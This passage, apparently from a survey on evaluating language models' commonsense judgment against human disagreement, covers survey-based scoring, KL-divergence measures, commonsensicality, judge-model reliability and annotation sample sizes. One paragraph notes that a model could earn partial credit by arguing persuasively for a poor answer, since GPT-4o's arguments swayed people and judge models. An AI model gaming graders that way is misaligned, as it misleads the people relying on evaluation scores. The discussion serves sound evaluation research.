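Under Chandak and colleagues' rule, this item would have to be removed or rewritten. But a question whose only answer was "accomplished" would have to nearly define the word, so it would test vocabulary more than social judgment. Some questions would need less work. The one about catching river water in an upright cup points fairly clearly to a waterfall, although a matcher would probably reject "under a weir".

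A list of reference answers would help, but it would probably be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that grading against references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers to factual questions and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. *Curse of Knowledge* (2025) reports that judge models often rely too heavily on a reference and mark down valid solutions that differ from it. For factual questions, the remedy is to look up the facts. In the 2026 study, judges given only the references scored 26 correct but unlisted answers at about 0.3 on average, while judges with retrieved facts gave them between 0.65 and 0.78. A question about how Ash feels can't be settled by looking up facts, but a survey can show what people expect.

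### Scoring answers against a survey

On the American game show *Family Feud*, contestants score points for guessing the popular answers to a survey of 100 people. Boratko, Li and colleagues (2020) turned this format into a test of everyday knowledge called *ProtoQA*. They took 9,762 training questions from fan websites and wrote 154 new ones for development and testing. For each new question, they collected answers from 100 online workers in the United States.

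Two experts each grouped every set of answers by general meaning, then agreed on a final version. Their independent groupings were similar, scoring 83 out of 100 on the BLANC measure. When Boratko and colleagues asked what people usually do before leaving for work, 43 answers involved showering or cleaning and 30 mentioned breakfast. Smaller groups included locking the door, saying goodbye and praying.

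A model submits a ranked list. Each answer that matches a cluster earns the number of people in it, and each cluster counts only once:

score for k answers = people in the clusters matched by the first k answers / people in the k largest clusters

When two answers are allowed, "grab a shower" and "eggs and coffee" score 43 + 30 = 73 of a possible 73 points, or 100%. "Have a shower" and "take a bath" score only 43 of 73, or 59%, because they belong to the same cluster. When one answer is allowed, breakfast scores 30 of a possible 43 points, or 70%, but it would score zero against an answer key with "take a shower" as the gold label.

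The test still leaves out a good deal of disagreement. Boratko and colleagues dropped every question whose eight largest clusters held fewer than 85 of the 100 answers, so the test excludes the questions with the most scattered answers. The experts could also mark an answer as invalid.

The automatic matching was also crude in 2020. The team tried matching answers by identical wording, by synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, and by similarity of meaning as measured by the language model RoBERTa. In the next table, precision is the share of a method's matches that human graders confirmed, and recall is the share of the graders' matches that the method found. The last two columns give scores for a single answer.

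| Matching method | Precision | Recall | GPT-2, trained on ProtoQA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical wording | 100% | 46.6% | 29.4% | 78.4% |
| WordNet | 99.6% | 58.1% | 36.4% | 78.4% |
| RoBERTa | 76.2% | 66.1% | 55.0% | 81.2% |

The gap between people and the 2019 model GPT-2 shrank from 49 points to 26 when only the matching method changed. As in CommonsenseQA, the human score comes from a group, here the pooled and ranked answers of 30 new people.

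### Comparing the whole distribution

A ProtoQA score depends on which clusters a model names and roughly in what order. A model could get full marks without knowing whether breakfast is nearly as common an answer as showering or far rarer. Cheng, Boratko and colleagues (2024), in *Every Answer Matters*, wanted a test that accounts for these proportions.

Their test, *commonsense frame completion*, asks for a detail that a sentence leaves out. A program identified the details missing from short sentences about daily life, such as "putting cheese on the pizza": who does it, why, with what, when or where. Cheng and colleagues chose 101 pairs of a sentence and a missing detail, and paid 100 workers 15 cents each to fill in every one. Experts then sorted the answers for each question into clusters, with a BLANC agreement of 0.76 out of 1.

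The model answers the same question many times, and a program assigns its answers to the human clusters. With p for people's share of a cluster and q for the model's, the score is:

KL divergence = sum of p × ln(p/q)

This divergence measures how much worse a model's log score is when it reports q instead of the true distribution p, so lower is better. If the model never gives an answer in a cluster, q is zero for that cluster and the divergence is infinite. To avoid this, Cheng and colleagues add one imaginary answer to every cluster before calculating the shares.

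#### Why did they boil the water?

One of their examples is the sentence "they boiled the water". The purpose could be to make tea, to cook or to kill germs. Suppose that 100 people and three models, each answering 100 times, give these answers:

| | Make tea | Cook | Kill germs | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50 | 35 | 15 | |
| Model that favors cooking | 35 | 50 | 15 | 0.05 |
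| Model that never mentions germs | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Model that always says tea | 100 | 0 | 0 | 1.34 |

With the imaginary answers added, people's counts are 51, 36 and 16 out of 103, and those of the model that never mentions germs are 61, 41 and 1. Its divergence is:

(51/103) × ln(51/61) + (36/103) × ln(36/41) + (16/103) × ln(16/1) ≈ −0.089 − 0.045 + 0.431 ≈ 0.30

Nearly all of the penalty comes from leaving out "germs." The other two models with imperfect distributions also lose points, but the first loses much less for getting the top answer wrong than the second does for leaving out a minority answer. Ranking these two by accuracy would reverse their order.

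The result depends on how the experts group the answers. An expert might reasonably put tea and cooking together as "preparing food or drink". The model that favors cooking would then match people exactly, while the one that omits germs would still score about 0.30.

The score also depends on the number of answers. If the imaginary answers are added to the raw counts, as the description suggests, the model that never mentions germs would score 0.14 with 30 answers, 0.30 with 100 and 0.64 with 1,000. The proportions are the same each time, but one imaginary answer makes up a smaller share of a larger sample.

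#### Results for people and models

A new group of 30 people scored 0.18 on the development questions and 0.06 on the 46 test questions. With five or six clusters, chance differences between groups of 30 and 100 people would alone produce a divergence of roughly 0.1, so people could hardly have done better.

On the test questions, GPT-4 scored 0.66 and Llama 2 scored 0.82. A version of GPT-2 trained on ProtoQA scored 0.61, slightly better than GPT-4, although GPT-4 was far more capable overall. The score evidently depends partly on producing short, varied answers in the style of a survey. The human group's smaller sample may also account for part of its lead. These models are now old. More recently, Jo trained a model with one billion parameters to reproduce the ProtoQA survey answers. On new questions, its average total variation from people fell only from 0.74 to 0.67, and for about a fifth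 of them, none of its answers matched any in the survey. Because the model was so small, this result is weak evidence about what the strongest models can do.

Cheng and colleagues also tested whether a program could replace the experts. The program used automatic clustering and WordNet matching, and its scores had a rank correlation of about 0.73 with scores based on the experts' clusters, compared with 0.25 for a ProtoQA-style score. The comparison favors their method because its scores and the expert-based scores were both KL divergences. The results show that a program can approximate the experts' sorting, but Cheng and colleagues did not ask the experts which model's answers seemed most sensible.

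The program was also weakest at the task the test was designed for. When Cheng and colleagues kept the answers in the right order and changed only their proportions, the correlation fell to 0.19. The program could detect when a model left out an answer such as "germs", but it could hardly detect whether the model gave that answer too often.

All the workers were English speakers in the United States. In places where tap water is unsafe, many more people would presumably say the water was boiled to kill germs, so the same model would get a different score.

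### A choice with a reason

Balepur and colleagues doubt that one short written answer suits subjective questions. They suggest keeping the options and asking the model to justify its choice. The choice would be checked against the gold label, and a grader would assess the explanation separately. A bad justification for the correct choice would reveal a gap in the model's knowledge, and a good argument for another option could earn partial credit.

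In the item about Ash, a model might choose "relieved" and write that a second failure would have been worse than the first. In the item about Robin and Aubrey, the explanation would show which missing fact the model had assumed, as people's written reasons can. The model must still choose an option, but it can explain why none of them fits well.

Balepur and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. They want explanations to be factual, convincing and consistent with the chosen answer, and acknowledge that graders would need reliable ways to measure these qualities. Rewarding convincingness is especially risky, because GPT-4o's arguments swayed both the people in Palta and colleagues' 2025 experiment and the 17 models that rated the same answers. A model could therefore earn partial credit by arguing skillfully for a poor choice.

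### Does the judge have its own opinion?

All these open formats need a person or a program to decide whether an answer is acceptable. The main objection to using a language model is that its judgments may reflect its own standard of what is reasonable.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether 13 judge models would follow false reference answers. For a question about a goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with a plausible alternative, the goalkeeper Jens Lehmann, or with a randomly chosen, unrelated person. The judges had to mark an answer correct if it matched the reference, even though the reference was false. On science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random false references and from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible ones, and it often rejected answers that matched the reference. GPT-5 lost about two points or less,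 and a Qwen3 model that reasoned before answering lost much less than the version that didn't.

Newer judges can therefore grade against a reference that differs from the answer they would give, as answer matching requires. But a judge that follows the reference will reject "relieved" for Ash. If the judge uses its own assessment instead, it may accept "relieved", but the score then depends on that assessment, and people may disagree with it.

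#### Judges on items that divide people

Several studies have checked judge models against people on disputed items, though none used written answers to Social IQa questions. In *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), 25 people rated each of 750 replies to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Judge models' ratings correlated less with people's average ratings on the replies that people disagreed about most. Some of this drop may be statistical, because widely spread ratings tend to average near the middle of the scale, and a narrow range of averages lowers the correlation.

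*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) found that the way researchers compared judge models with people explained much of the models' apparent advantage on disputed items in other studies. Six people rated how well notes attached to software changes explained the reasons for them. On the notes that divided people, GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63 on Krippendorff's alpha, while the people's agreement with each other was 0.40. But a median is steadier than one person's rating, so it is easier to agree with. When He and colleagues compared each person with the median of the other five, agreement rose to 0.57, and GPT-4's remaining lead could have been chance.

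In ratings of short descriptions of computer code, He and colleagues found another problem: selecting items because two people disagree on them guarantees that those two will look inconsistent. When a third person replaced GPT-4-turbo as the judge, that person appeared to beat the other two by even more than the model had.

Newer models did not consistently improve on the older judges. On the disputed notes, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.50 and 0.56, about the same as a person. They compared less well with people on code descriptions whose content all three human raters had scored identically, where the models' agreement with those ratings was between 0.52 and 0.68. These tasks are specialized, and models may be closer to people on everyday questions, but these results are not evidence of that.

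#### Asking people which answers are reasonable

Researchers need to check a judge model against people before they rely on it, but the usual check reduces people's ratings to a single gold label, as an answer key does. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, point out that someone asked whether a comment is toxic may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. If they have to pick one, people may lean toward "no" and a judge model toward "yes", even though both would have accepted either answer. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxicity. The model that scored best on the usual check performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for this effect.

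They recommend letting raters mark every option they consider reasonable. For the question about what Alex will want to do next, researchers could show people a range of written answers, including "order a pizza", and ask which ones make sense. They could then choose the judge model that accepts and rejects the same answers as people.

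## Can a model be compared with a population instead of an answer key?

A survey of what people believe can replace the answer key. *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models* (Nguyen, Watts and Whiting, 2025) used a 2022 survey of 4,407 short statements, such as "A ball is round" and "Eighty percent of success is showing up". 2,046 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers each rated 50 statements, so each statement received about 23 ratings. For each statement, workers answered yes or no to whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would.

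Nearly 1,300 of the statements came from ConceptNet and ATOMIC, the databases behind CommonsenseQA and Social IQa. The rest were aphorisms, claims from news stories and political campaign emails, and sentences that online participants wrote. Nguyen and colleagues asked 35 language models the same two questions.

### Scoring a model as one more respondent

The majority answer to a statement is "agree" if at least half of its raters agreed with it. Every respondent, whether a person or a model, then gets three scores:

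consensus = share of statements on which the respondent's own answer matches the majority answer

awareness = share of statements on which the respondent correctly predicts the majority answer

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

For example, 89% of raters agreed that an accountant is good at mathematics and logic, 86% that experience is imperative to run a country, and 57% that eighty percent of success is showing up. Suppose a model rejects the last statement and accepts the other two, but correctly predicts that most people would accept all three. Its consensus is 2/3 and its awareness is 1, so its commonsensicality is √(2/3 × 1) ≈ 0.82. Claude 3 Opus did reject the statement about showing up while correctly predicting that most people would accept it.

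The square root of the product is the *geometric mean*. It falls below the ordinary average when the two scores differ, so a good score on one can't fully make up for a poor score on the other. A respondent who answered by coin flip would score about 50% on all three measures.

| Respondent | Released | Consensus | Awareness | Commonsensicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x22B | April 2024 | 80.7% | 84.0% | 82.3% |
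| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 78.0% | 83.3% | 80.6% |
| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 79.9% | 80.9% | 80.4% |
| Median person | – | – | – | 79.4% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9% | 79.6% | 75.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 73.4% | 77.4% | 75.4% |
| Flan-T5-Small | October 2022 | 34.4% | 33.9% | 34.2% |

Of the 35 models, 25 scored below the human median. The best, Mixtral-8x22B, ranked above 64.5% of people. All the models except GPT-5 had come out by June 2024, so the ranking is now out of date.

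Models can rank differently on commonsensicality than on a test with an answer key. On OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test of elementary science and everyday facts, GPT-4o got 96.6% right and the much smaller Mistral-7B got 77.6%. On commonsensicality, Mistral-7B scored higher, with 80.4% to GPT-4o's 75.2%.

#### What the ranking against people can show

Each person rated only 50 statements. To make the comparison fair, Nguyen and colleagues scored the model on the same 50 statements as each person, so both scores are noisy. If we treat them as percentages of 50 independent answers, the difference between them has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

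If everyone had the same underlying score of 79.4%, Mixtral-8x22B's lead of 2.9 points would be about 0.37 standard errors. Chance variation in the 50 statements would then put it ahead of about 64% of people, which is almost exactly the published figure. People do differ (earlier research found that those who read other people's emotions well tend to score higher), but the ranking can't show by how much.

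People also have a small advantage, because their own answers help determine the majority. When Nguyen and colleagues counted each model's vote toward the majority, the models' scores rose by one or two points and their ranking hardly changed. One more model, an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo, would then score above the human median of 79.4%.

#### Is siding with the majority common sense?

A respondent can score 100% only by agreeing with the majority on every statement, so a sensible minority opinion always lowers the score. Scoring a model by its agreement with a random person has the same drawback. The awareness score helps to separate holding an unusual opinion from misjudging other people. GPT-5 ranked 25th of the 35 models on consensus but 11th on awareness, so its low overall score came more from its own answers than from its predictions about people.

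Nguyen and colleagues defend the measure with the idea from sociology that common sense is the knowledge members of a community share and can rely on one another to have. On this view, someone who rejects what nearly everyone accepts lacks common sense, whatever the merits of their opinion. This is persuasive for "A ball is round" but less so for "Governments should offer a path to citizenship for millions of illegal immigrants", on which 14 of the models gave different answers to the two questions.

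More than a fifth of the statements came from news stories and campaign emails. Half the raters were Democrats and a quarter were Republicans, so the majority answer to a political statement partly reflects who took the survey. Almost all the models scored significantly higher when Nguyen and colleagues counted only factual statements or only statements about the physical world.

### Treating one model as a whole population

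Nguyen and colleagues also used each model to simulate a population. If a model gives the answer "yes" a probability of 90%, they treat this as 90 of 100 simulated people saying yes. They can then score each statement instead of each respondent:

consensus = 2 × |share who agree − 0.5|

awareness = share who correctly predict the majority answer

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

Consensus is 0 when people are evenly split and 1 when they all agree or all disagree. Of the 22 people who rated "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 agreed and 21 thought that most others would. The statement's consensus is 2 × |0.864 − 0.5| = 0.73, its awareness is 0.95, and its commonsensicality is about 0.83. In the population simulated with GPT-3.5, 95% agreed with the statement but only 40% thought that others would, so its commonsensicality is √(0.90 × 0.40) = 0.60.

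If a model simulates people well, the same statements should score high in both populations. Falcon-180B, an open model from 2023, had the highest correlation with people's scores, at 0.43. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.13. When Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly split the human raters into two random halves, the halves' scores correlated at 0.60.

The gap between 0.43 and 0.60 understates how far the models were from people. Each half of the human sample had only about 12 ratings per statement, while the models' scores were compared with the less noisy results from all 23. A standard correction, the Spearman–Brown formula, estimates the correlation between two human groups of the full size:

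2 × 0.60 / (1 + 0.60) = 0.75

Nguyen and colleagues combined all 35 models in one statistical model, which explained 36% of the variation in people's scores. This is equivalent to a correlation of 0.60, which was still below 0.75 even though they had fitted the combination to human scores.

#### Does a probability stand for a share of people?

A model's probability of 57% for "yes" could mean that 57% of people would agree, or that the model has only weak evidence about a statement that nearly everyone would accept. For "Eighty percent of success is showing up", 57% would match people's answers exactly. If the model also gave 57% for "The Pope is the leader of the Catholic Church", it would be missing common knowledge, and a population simulated from that probability would wrongly appear divided on the statement.

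Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that reading probabilities as shares is an assumption without a theoretical basis. The assumption is also a poor fit for many of the models they tested, whose probabilities were mostly close to 0 or 1 even on statements that divided people. They suspect that training chat models to give preferred answers pushes the probabilities toward 0 or 1.

The simulated shares also depend on a setting called *temperature*. Raising it makes a model's probabilities more even, and lowering it makes them more extreme. If a model gives "yes" 90% at the default temperature of 1, it would give 75% at 2 and about 99% at 0.5. The statement's consensus score would be 0.80, 0.50 or 0.98, respectively, although the model and its most probable answer stay the same. Nguyen and colleagues kept the default because they wanted to test the models as people normally use them.

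A model's answers can also depend on how a question is worded. In the doctoral thesis *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) reports that LaMDA, a Google model tested in 2022, gave different answers depending on whether a question described family as "important", "not important" or "unimportant". Johnson's benchmark therefore averages a model's probabilities over several wordings of each question.

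A more direct method is to ask the model what percentage of people would agree. A model could then answer 57% for the aphorism and 99% for the Pope, regardless of how confident it was in its own opinion. In Ni and colleagues' study of annotator disagreement, asking for a percentage worked better than counting repeated answers.

### Lists with several correct answers

A multiple-choice test can allow for more than one good answer without a survey of thousands of people. The simplest way is to judge each option separately, as TG-CSR does. TG-CSR is one of the two collections in Kejriwal and colleagues' noise audit. *A Theoretically Grounded Benchmark for Semantic Evaluation of Machine Common Sense* (Santos, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of its questions about Chloe, who is planning a three-week trip to Europe with friends. One asks how Chloe felt after removing destinations in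 France from the trip. The ten options include "sad", "frustrated", "conflicted", "excited" and "better".

Annotators rated how well each option fitted the question, from 1 (bad fit) to 4 (very good fit), with 2 for "not sure". A model answers yes or no for each option, so it can accept both "sad" and "frustrated". In this format, "proud", "relieved" and "accomplished" could all count as correct answers to the Social IQa question about how Ash felt after retaking the test.

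The answer key still loses information. Santos and colleagues averaged the ratings and reduced them to yes or no, because models give only those two answers. When they calculated human performance, they counted ratings of 3 and 4 as yes and ratings of 1 and 2 as no. An annotator who was unsure whether Chloe felt conflicted therefore counted as saying she did not. The team later released the six annotators' individual labels, which Santos, Mulvehill and colleagues (2023) describe in *TG-CSR*, so other researchers can recover the differences between their ratings.

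The right answer for most of the question-and-option pairs is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would have high accuracy. Santos and colleagues instead used the *F1 score*, which combines the share of a model's "yes" answers that are correct with the share of all correct options that it identifies. A model that identifies none scores zero. People scored about 80% on the first set of questions, and the best of the four models in the 2022 paper scored 60%.

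Rating options separately can also show that both sentences in a pair are plausible, or that one is only slightly more plausible than the other. In the original version of ComVE, the other collection in the noise audit, a model sees two sentences, such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple", and picks the more plausible one. It must choose one even when people find both reasonable. Nananukul and colleagues built their plausibility dataset by collecting new human ratings for this test, with several graded ratings per sentence.

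#### Combining answers with "and", "or" and "neither"

Junias and Pacheco (2026), in *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA*, kept the multiple-choice format but put two answers in every option. They took about 5,000 questions from CommonsenseQA and had GPT-4o-mini write three plausible and four implausible answers to each. A program then joined the answers in pairs. One question asks where Sammy might go to be where the people are:

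| Connective | Meaning | Example of a correct option |
|---|---|---|
| AND | both answers are plausible | local events AND social venues |
| OR | at least one answer is plausible | local events OR empty parks |
| NEITHER/NOR | neither answer is plausible | NEITHER quiet retreats NOR empty parks |

The benchmark has 19,996 items with four options each. In a quarter of them, the options use different connectives.

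LLaMA-3.1-8B got 72.2% right on the original CommonsenseQA. It did about as well on the AND items (72.0%), worse on the OR items (62.2%) and far worse on the NEITHER/NOR items (13.9%). Random guessing would get 25%, so the model must have picked wrong options systematically, perhaps because they contained plausible answers and it failed to account for the negation. Gemini 3 Flash did better, but its score fell from 82.5% on AND items to 39.6% on NEITHER/NOR items.

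Junias and Pacheco conclude that CommonsenseQA overestimates commonsense reasoning, but the NEITHER/NOR items are the least reliable part of the new benchmark. Two annotators checked the answers to 250 questions by judging, as in the survey, whether they found an answer correct and whether most others would. After they resolved their disagreements, their judgments supported only 73.6% of the NEITHER/NOR labels, compared with 89.2% for AND and 96.4% for OR. People got 70% of the NEITHER/NOR items right, but they answered only ten, so the margin of error is nearly 30 points.

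Training on the benchmark removed most of the difficulty. Flan-T5-base, a 2022 model with about 250 million parameters, scored 89.2 on NEITHER/NOR items after training. It may have learned to handle negation, or to recognize which answers GPT-4o-mini had written as plausible. Testing the trained model on the options without the questions would help distinguish these explanations.

The connectives let the benchmark accept two sensible places for Sammy to go, but they can't show whether most people would think of local events and hardly anyone of social venues. Each item still has a single gold label, so someone who thinks an empty park is a reasonable place to look for people gets no credit.

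### Whose answers should count?

To replace the answer key with a population, someone must first decide which population to use. The raters in Nguyen and colleagues' survey were nearly all in the United States. Their average age was 44, about 80% were white, and 62% had at least a four-year college degree. Raters were asked whether "most other people" would agree, but they weren't told which people, so they may have had different groups in mind.

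Santos and colleagues ran into this problem with a small team while developing TG-CSR. They disagreed about how to pack a suitcase and whether it was sensible to bring wine to a picnic. They assume that age, sex and cultural background explain the differences, and they point out that drinking in public parks is usually illegal in the United States and many other countries. They removed the items they could not agree on. These anecdotes show only that such differences can arise in ordinary questions.

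There is better evidence for moral and social values. Johnson compared the probabilities that PaLM, a 2022 Google model, gave to World Values Survey answers with the answers people gave in different countries. On whether people would object to having homosexuals as neighbors, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. How well the model appears to match "people" therefore depends on which country a researcher chooses. Countries probably differ more on values than on boiling water or mopping floors, so the choice of country may matter less for everyday items.

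Combining countries doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 80% of people in one country and 30% in another think wine belongs at a picnic. With equal numbers from each, the pooled share is 55%. A model that reports 55% matches the pooled sample but is 25 points off in both countries. In the second country, it also gets the majority answer wrong. A test could instead name the country in the question and compare the model with people there. This would check whether the model knows how customs differ.

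### How many people should rate each item?

Once researchers have chosen a population, they need enough people to estimate how it divides. If a share p of the population would choose an answer, the standard error of the share in a random sample of n people is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For a true share of 60% and five people, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 5) ≈ 0.22, or 22 percentage points. Palta and colleagues collected five ratings per answer, and three to five is common. The next table compares five ratings with the average of 23 in Nguyen and colleagues' survey and the 100 in ChaosNLI.

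| Ratings per item | Standard error for a 60% share | Chance that the sample has the wrong majority | Average consensus score when people are evenly split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 32% | 0.38 |
| 23 | 10 points | 16% | 0.17 |
| 100 | 5 points | 2% | 0.08 |

The last column should be zero, because an evenly split population has no consensus. But a random sample almost always leans one way, and the formula counts a lean in either direction as agreement, so small samples overstate how much people agree.

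More ratings per item mean fewer items for the same money. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) used simulations to study this trade-off. They resampled real people's ratings to create a reference group and two artificial models. One model answered just as people did, and the other had 30% of its answers randomly altered. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings that would show the first model to be significantly better.

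The best number of ratings depended on the scoring method and the dataset. In one collection, the same 123 people had rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. Comparing majority answers on these conversations required 5,000 ratings in total, with 40 per item. Comparing the shares of people who gave each answer required only 1,000, but with 100 per item. On a collection of social media comments, one rating per item was enough for majority answers, and 20 worked best for shares.

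At 100 ratings per item, a thousand ratings cover only ten items. That was enough in the simulation because the worse model's errors were spread randomly over all the items. A real model might do well on questions about kitchens but poorly on questions about friendships, and a test of ten items could easily fail to show this.

Someone who is strict about one comment is probably strict about the next, so 50 ratings from one person carry less information than 50 from different people. When Pandita and colleagues took this into account in their simulations for the social media comments, the number of ratings needed to compare majority answers rose from 500 to 2,500.

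Earlier work by overlapping teams also favored more ratings per item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, found that when answers were numerical scores, adding ratings per item often helped more than adding items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, found that for categorical answers, 1,000 ratings or fewer in total could be enough if each item had more than ten.

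This advice doesn't hold for every scoring rule. Suppose that researchers compare two models by the squared distance between their stated probabilities and individual people's answers. With N items and K independent ratings of each, the uncertainty in the models' average difference is:

variance = (variation between items) / N + (variation between people on the same item) / (N × K)

If the total number of ratings, N × K, is fixed, the second part stays the same and the first shrinks as N grows. So the best way to rank the models is to use as many items as possible, even with one rating each. But a single rating can't show whether people disagree about an item, so a test meant to measure disagreement item by item still needs many ratings per item.

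Large samples of ratings would be affordable for the existing benchmarks. Nie and colleagues paid about five cents per rating for ChaosNLI in 2020. At that rate, 100 ratings per item would cost about $6,000 for the roughly 1,200 CommonsenseQA test items and $11,000 for the 2,224 Social IQa test items. At the 33 cents per rating that Palta and colleagues paid in their 2025 follow-up, the totals would be about $40,000 and $73,000.
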